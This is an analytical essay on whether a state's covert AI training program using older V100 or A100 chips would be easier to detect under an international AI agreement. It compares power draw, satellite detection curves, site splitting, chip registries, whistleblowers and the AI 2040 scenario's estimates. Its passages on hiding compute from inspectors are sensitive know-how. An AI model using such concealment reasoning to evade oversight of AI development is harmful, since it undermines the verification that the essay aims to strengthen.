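With 10 megawatts of IT power, a covert program could run V100s equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 15,000. Satellite searches begin to work somewhere near that power. The searches would probably miss a program equivalent to a few hundred H100s and would have a good chance of finding one equivalent to 100,000, whether it used V100s or GB200s. Old chips therefore affect a program's visibility most between those sizes.

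### From old chips to discovery

V100s and A100s would arguably make a covert program more likely to be discovered, because they need more power than modern chips for the same work, and using more power gives the program a larger signature.

V100s and A100s need more power than modern chips if a covert program has a fixed job and a fixed deadline. A more efficient building would save little of that power, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes almost all the growth in supercomputers' computation per watt to more efficient chips. But a covert program sets its own deadline. On the same power, V100s would finish a job of 10^25 FLOP in about 250 days, compared with 33 for GB200s. If the chance of exposure were 2% each month, the total risk would be about 15% with V100s and 2% with GB200s.

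More power also produces more heat, which requires more cooling equipment. Compressors and fans are visible, and ground sensors can detect their noise and vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since somebody has to place them near the site. Other traces don't grow with power. A training cluster sends little data to the outside world whatever chips it uses, and a state that already owns its V100s leaves fewer purchase records than one buying GB200s.

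The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a larger signature leads to discovery. An extra 40 kilowatts at a small site would probably go unnoticed, and a site that already draws 60 megawatts might be found even without an extra 400.

### The 10-megawatt limit in computing power

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s, at 1 kilowatt each. Based on the rated power of complete systems, 10 megawatts would run fewer H100s, and very different numbers of other chips. The last column of the table is based on 10 megawatts of IT power and 35% utilization.

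| Hardware | H100-equivalents on 10 MW, before cooling | H100-equivalents on 10 MW, with cooling (PUE 1.14) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, DGX-2 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 17 days |
| A100 | 3,900 | 3,400 | 9 days |
| H100 | 7,800 | 6,900 | 4 days |
| GB200 | 15,000 | 13,300 | 2 days |

If every program above the limit were detected and none below it, choosing V100s over GB200s would expose a program only if it had between 2,000 and 15,000 H100-equivalents. For A100s, the range would start at 3,900. A program of 5,000 would draw 25 megawatts with V100s and 3.3 megawatts with GB200s, so only the V100s would expose it. A program of 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which MIRI's draft agreement requires registration, would draw 79 kilowatts with V100s and 11 kilowatts with GB200s, both too little for a satellite search to detect.

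The last column shows how hard it would be to enforce an agreement as strict as MIRI's, which bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. With 10 megawatts, a covert program could break the ban within three weeks using any of these chips. Even with 1 megawatt, it would need less than six months using V100s. The older chips' extra power use would help inspectors much more under an agreement that permits larger runs.

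In reality, the chance of discovery rises gradually with power. Nobody has measured how fast, so the next table uses two invented curves, both of which give a 10-megawatt site an even chance of being discovered. On the gentle curve, the odds of discovery are proportional to IT power, so a 20-megawatt site has odds of 2 to 1. On the steep curve, the odds are proportional to the square of IT power, so the same site has odds of 4 to 1.

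| H100-equivalents | V100s, gentle curve | GB200s, gentle curve | V100s, steep curve | GB200s, steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 6% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 40% | 96% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 87% | over 99% | 98% |

On both curves, old chips make the largest difference at 10,000 H100-equivalents, where V100s add 43 or 66 percentage points. They add much less at 100,000. At 1,000 they add 19 to 27 points, an effect that would not appear at all with a sharp limit.

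The results from Clymer's image classifier don't establish which curve is more accurate. The classifier missed four sites below 10 megawatts, which had a 61% chance of happening under the gentle curve and an 89% chance under the steep one. It correctly classified every site it checked above 10 megawatts, which fits the steep curve better, but how much better depends on how many of these sites there were and how large they were.

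Both curves also apply only to operators that do not try to hide. If a state does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose concealment raised the power at which a site has an even chance of being found from 10 megawatts to 100. Each row of the table would then describe a program ten times as large, and old chips would make the largest difference at 100,000 H100-equivalents. Concealment would lower the chance of finding any one site, but V100s would still be harder to hide than GB200s.

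The range of 10,000 to 100,000 also depends on the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use 1 kilowatt per H100, so the range corresponds to 10 to 100 megawatts of IT power. The same power would run 2,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were V100s, or 15,000 to 150,000 if they were GB200s.

### Objections to the argument

**Old servers can make an AI site look ordinary.** According to Epoch AI, AI data centers are unusual for how much power they use in a small space. A room with one DGX-2 per rack doesn't concentrate power this way, and from outside it may look like any commercial data center. The servers could also be in a large building, where cooling towers would not stand out.

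Old chips have an advantage in a covert program because air-cooled V100 servers can go into an existing room that could not cool a 120-kilowatt rack of GB200s. The state then avoids construction, which is often the easiest stage to see. Low density alone is not an advantage of old chips, since GB200s could also be spread out in a large, half-empty building.

Looking like an ordinary data center also protects a site only if inspectors ignore ordinary data centers, and under an agreement they would have good reason to ask what each large one contained. To find a V100 facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to check only about 200 data centers worldwide, compared with about 700 for a GB200 facility of the same capacity.

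A program can divide its chips among several sites. Ten sites could each hold a tenth of the V100 facility's chips and draw about 5 megawatts of IT power, half the detection limit. That would defeat a search with a sharp cutoff at 10 megawatts. If the odds of detection rise gradually with power, splitting the chips helps much less, because investigators get ten chances to find a site.

On the gentle curve, each small site has a 33% chance of discovery. If the chances are independent, investigators have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the ten, compared with 83% for the single large site. On the steep curve, dividing the program lowers the risk of discovery only from 96% to 89%. Assuming independence may overstate the investigators' chances, since a disguise that works at one site might work at all ten. But finding one site would show them what to look for.

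More sites also need more guards, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal the program. A program using GB200s would avoid this problem because all its equipment would fit in one 6.6-megawatt site.

A state controls its own grid, so it can withhold its utilities' records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing power use is relatively easy at any size, but they still see value in combining electricity records with satellite images because they treat the two as independent. That assumption is reasonable for a company hiding from its own government. A government hiding from other countries would plan for both kinds of search, so its chances of escaping them would not be independent.

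The extra load of old chips is therefore weak protection unless the agreement gives inspectors access to meters. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can also make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, and that inspectors could presume a state that refuses has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, foreign investigators have to rely on heat and cooling equipment, which don't depend on what the utility discloses.

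**Old chips may be missing from the records.** This is the most serious objection, because unrecorded chips would make a program harder to find. Using old chips would then make the program easier to find overall only if the larger footprint outweighed that advantage.

The gentle curve allows a rough comparison. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a satellite search misses the V100 site 17% of the time and the GB200 site 60% of the time. V100s that left no paper trail would therefore be the safer choice only if records exposed diverted GB200s more than 72% of the time. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the break-even point falls to 29%. As tracking of new chips improved, small programs would have reason to switch to old hardware before large programs did.

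Current records of modern chips are not nearly that good. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, while all the V100s in use at their peak would supply only about 111,000. A state that can obtain modern chips on that scale has little need for V100s, but that could change once an agreement closed the smuggling routes.

### The AI Futures Project's model

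A larger model of covert programs accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario that the American nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and to inspect each other's data centers. *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, but it also estimates how much China could hide if it tried.

A supplement on covert projects puts a covert Chinese program's share of the world's AI computing power at between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval), according to a reader who quotes it in a comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both countries carry out their plans competently, and that the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence of violation". American intelligence agencies might therefore strongly suspect a program that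 the estimate counts as successful.

The estimate deals more with gathering the chips than with running them in secret afterwards. The median given in the same discussion is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which, according to a reply, is before any later detection.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) gives 0.001% of the scenario's computing power as about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 280 million. The range of 0.1% to 1.4% is then 280,000 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. GB200s would need 185 megawatts to 2.6 gigawatts of IT power to match that range, and about 1 gigawatt to match the median. The scenario may define an H100-equivalent differently, and chips made in 2029 may use less power, but such a program would still be far above the 10-megawatt limit if it were at a single site.

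No state could build the covert program in the AI Futures Project's main estimate from legacy chips. All the V100s in use at their peak would supply 0.04% of the scenario's total, and China's A100s and A800s would supply about the same, by the highest estimate of its purchases. Either stock is less than half of the low end of the range. The program would have to use mostly modern hardware, so the larger footprint of old chips has almost no effect on the estimate.

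In the Plan A scenario, investigators use power consumption mainly to find the biggest sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says most chips are in giant data centers that use whole power plants' worth of electricity and are hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through chip companies' customer records. The supplement reportedly also considers a covert program under a hydroelectric dam and argues that it would probably fail. Electricity would be plentiful at a dam, so the power bill would be a small obstacle.

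In the scenario, old chips are among those missing from the records. Investigators cannot determine where about 1% of the computing power sold ended up, mostly because smugglers did not record their customers and owners had retired some chips. They later use satellite images to find data centers that hold half of the missing computing power. To find the rest, both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

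The half that investigators find comes from a story, and nobody has tested whether satellites could find that much. It would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 900 megawatts of GB200s. Investigators could plausibly find the equipment if it were in a few large sites. Retired V100s scattered among sites of a few megawatts would more likely go undetected.

Within a year of the deal in the scenario, investigators account for the holdings of every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That capacity takes 22,000 V100s, which would draw 14 megawatts before cooling, about the size at which a satellite search would begin to work. The same capacity in GB200s would draw less than 2 megawatts, so satellites would probably not find an owner who stayed out of the accounts.

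#### How long a hidden program would take

The AI Futures Project expects a covert program to be small and slow. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone speaking for the authors says it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. They give it around a 10% chance of reaching AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without detection, and they give the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

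The slowness comes from an estimated relationship between computing power and the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a thirtyfold cut would make it take 14 times as long. Hamamoto lists the authors' estimate for an unrestrained race as about a year, which a thirtyfold cut would extend to about 14 years. That is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's account, in which the hidden program needs more than a decade.

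The same relationship can be used to estimate how much old chips would slow a program with a limited power supply. A100s provide 3.9 times less computation than GB200s on the same power, which would make progress about three times slower. V100s provide 7.5 times less and would make it about five times slower. A delay of that size matters more to such a program than its electricity bill, and it gives investigators more years to find the program.

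These calculations assume that computing power remains the main constraint. One commenter asks whether a secret program might discover a radically different, more brain-like design that needs far less of it. The reply is that sudden improvements that work without large amounts of computing seem to have been rare. Astral Codex Ten expects gradual progress to cause a similar problem eventually. Once university-sized machines can train dangerous AI, a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to break an agreement, and a stock of V100s might be one of them.

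The AI Futures Project says that its model remains substantially uncertain, that its own team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal.

### Power, informants and chip records

The table shows how many of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include each measure for finding hidden chips, and the likely effect of using V100s instead of GB200s. The counts don't show how much weight a proposal gives to a measure.

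| Measure | Proposals, out of eight | Likely effect of using V100s |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 | Harder to find, if sales records are missing |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Easier to find, at middle sizes |
| Power monitoring | 5 | Easier to find, with the utility's cooperation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | Easier to find, because the site needs more staff |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 | Easier to find, because the site needs more staff |
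| Ground sensors for noise and vibration | 1 | Easier to confirm, once somebody suspects the site |

Scher and Thiergart list the widest range of ways to detect hidden sites, including electricity records and ground sensors, although they prefer tracking chips. They give 5,000 H100s as an example of a cluster that a state could probably hide. Matching that cluster with V100s would take about four times as much power, so searching for buildings would be more promising and tracking chips less so.

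Baker and colleagues rely much more on people. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Three use technology in or around the chips, and the others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They class satellite images as a less robust supplement. They want power meters inside declared data centers, to check that the reported work accounts for all the computation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, Baker and colleagues do not propose power monitoring to find hidden sites.

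Their technical layers would also work differently for old chips after discovery. Security features built into a chip can record what it does, but chips without them might need replacing. Inspectors could instead attach external devices, such as power sensors or network taps, to existing hardware, but these devices still need development. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think external devices might cover chips that lack built-in security, and suggest shutting a site down completely if monitoring leaves too much doubt.

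Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first of the problems they consider to become unmanageable as agreements set lower limits. They use chip records to estimate a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That figure probably leaves out nearly all V100s. The V100s that still work would add between 13,000 and 97,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how long the chips last.

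If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement began, because no more chips could reach secret sites. Hidden V100s would become less of a concern over time, since a covert program could replace broken ones only from its own spares.

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, although their success depends on how many accomplices a covert program has and how loyal they are. The number of old chips may therefore matter as much as their power use. At one failure per chip every 2.9 to 9 years, a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have 24 to 75 failures a day with V100s and one to four with GB200s. Some failures need only a restart, but the V100 facility would still need a much larger repair crew, and everyone in it would know that the site existed.
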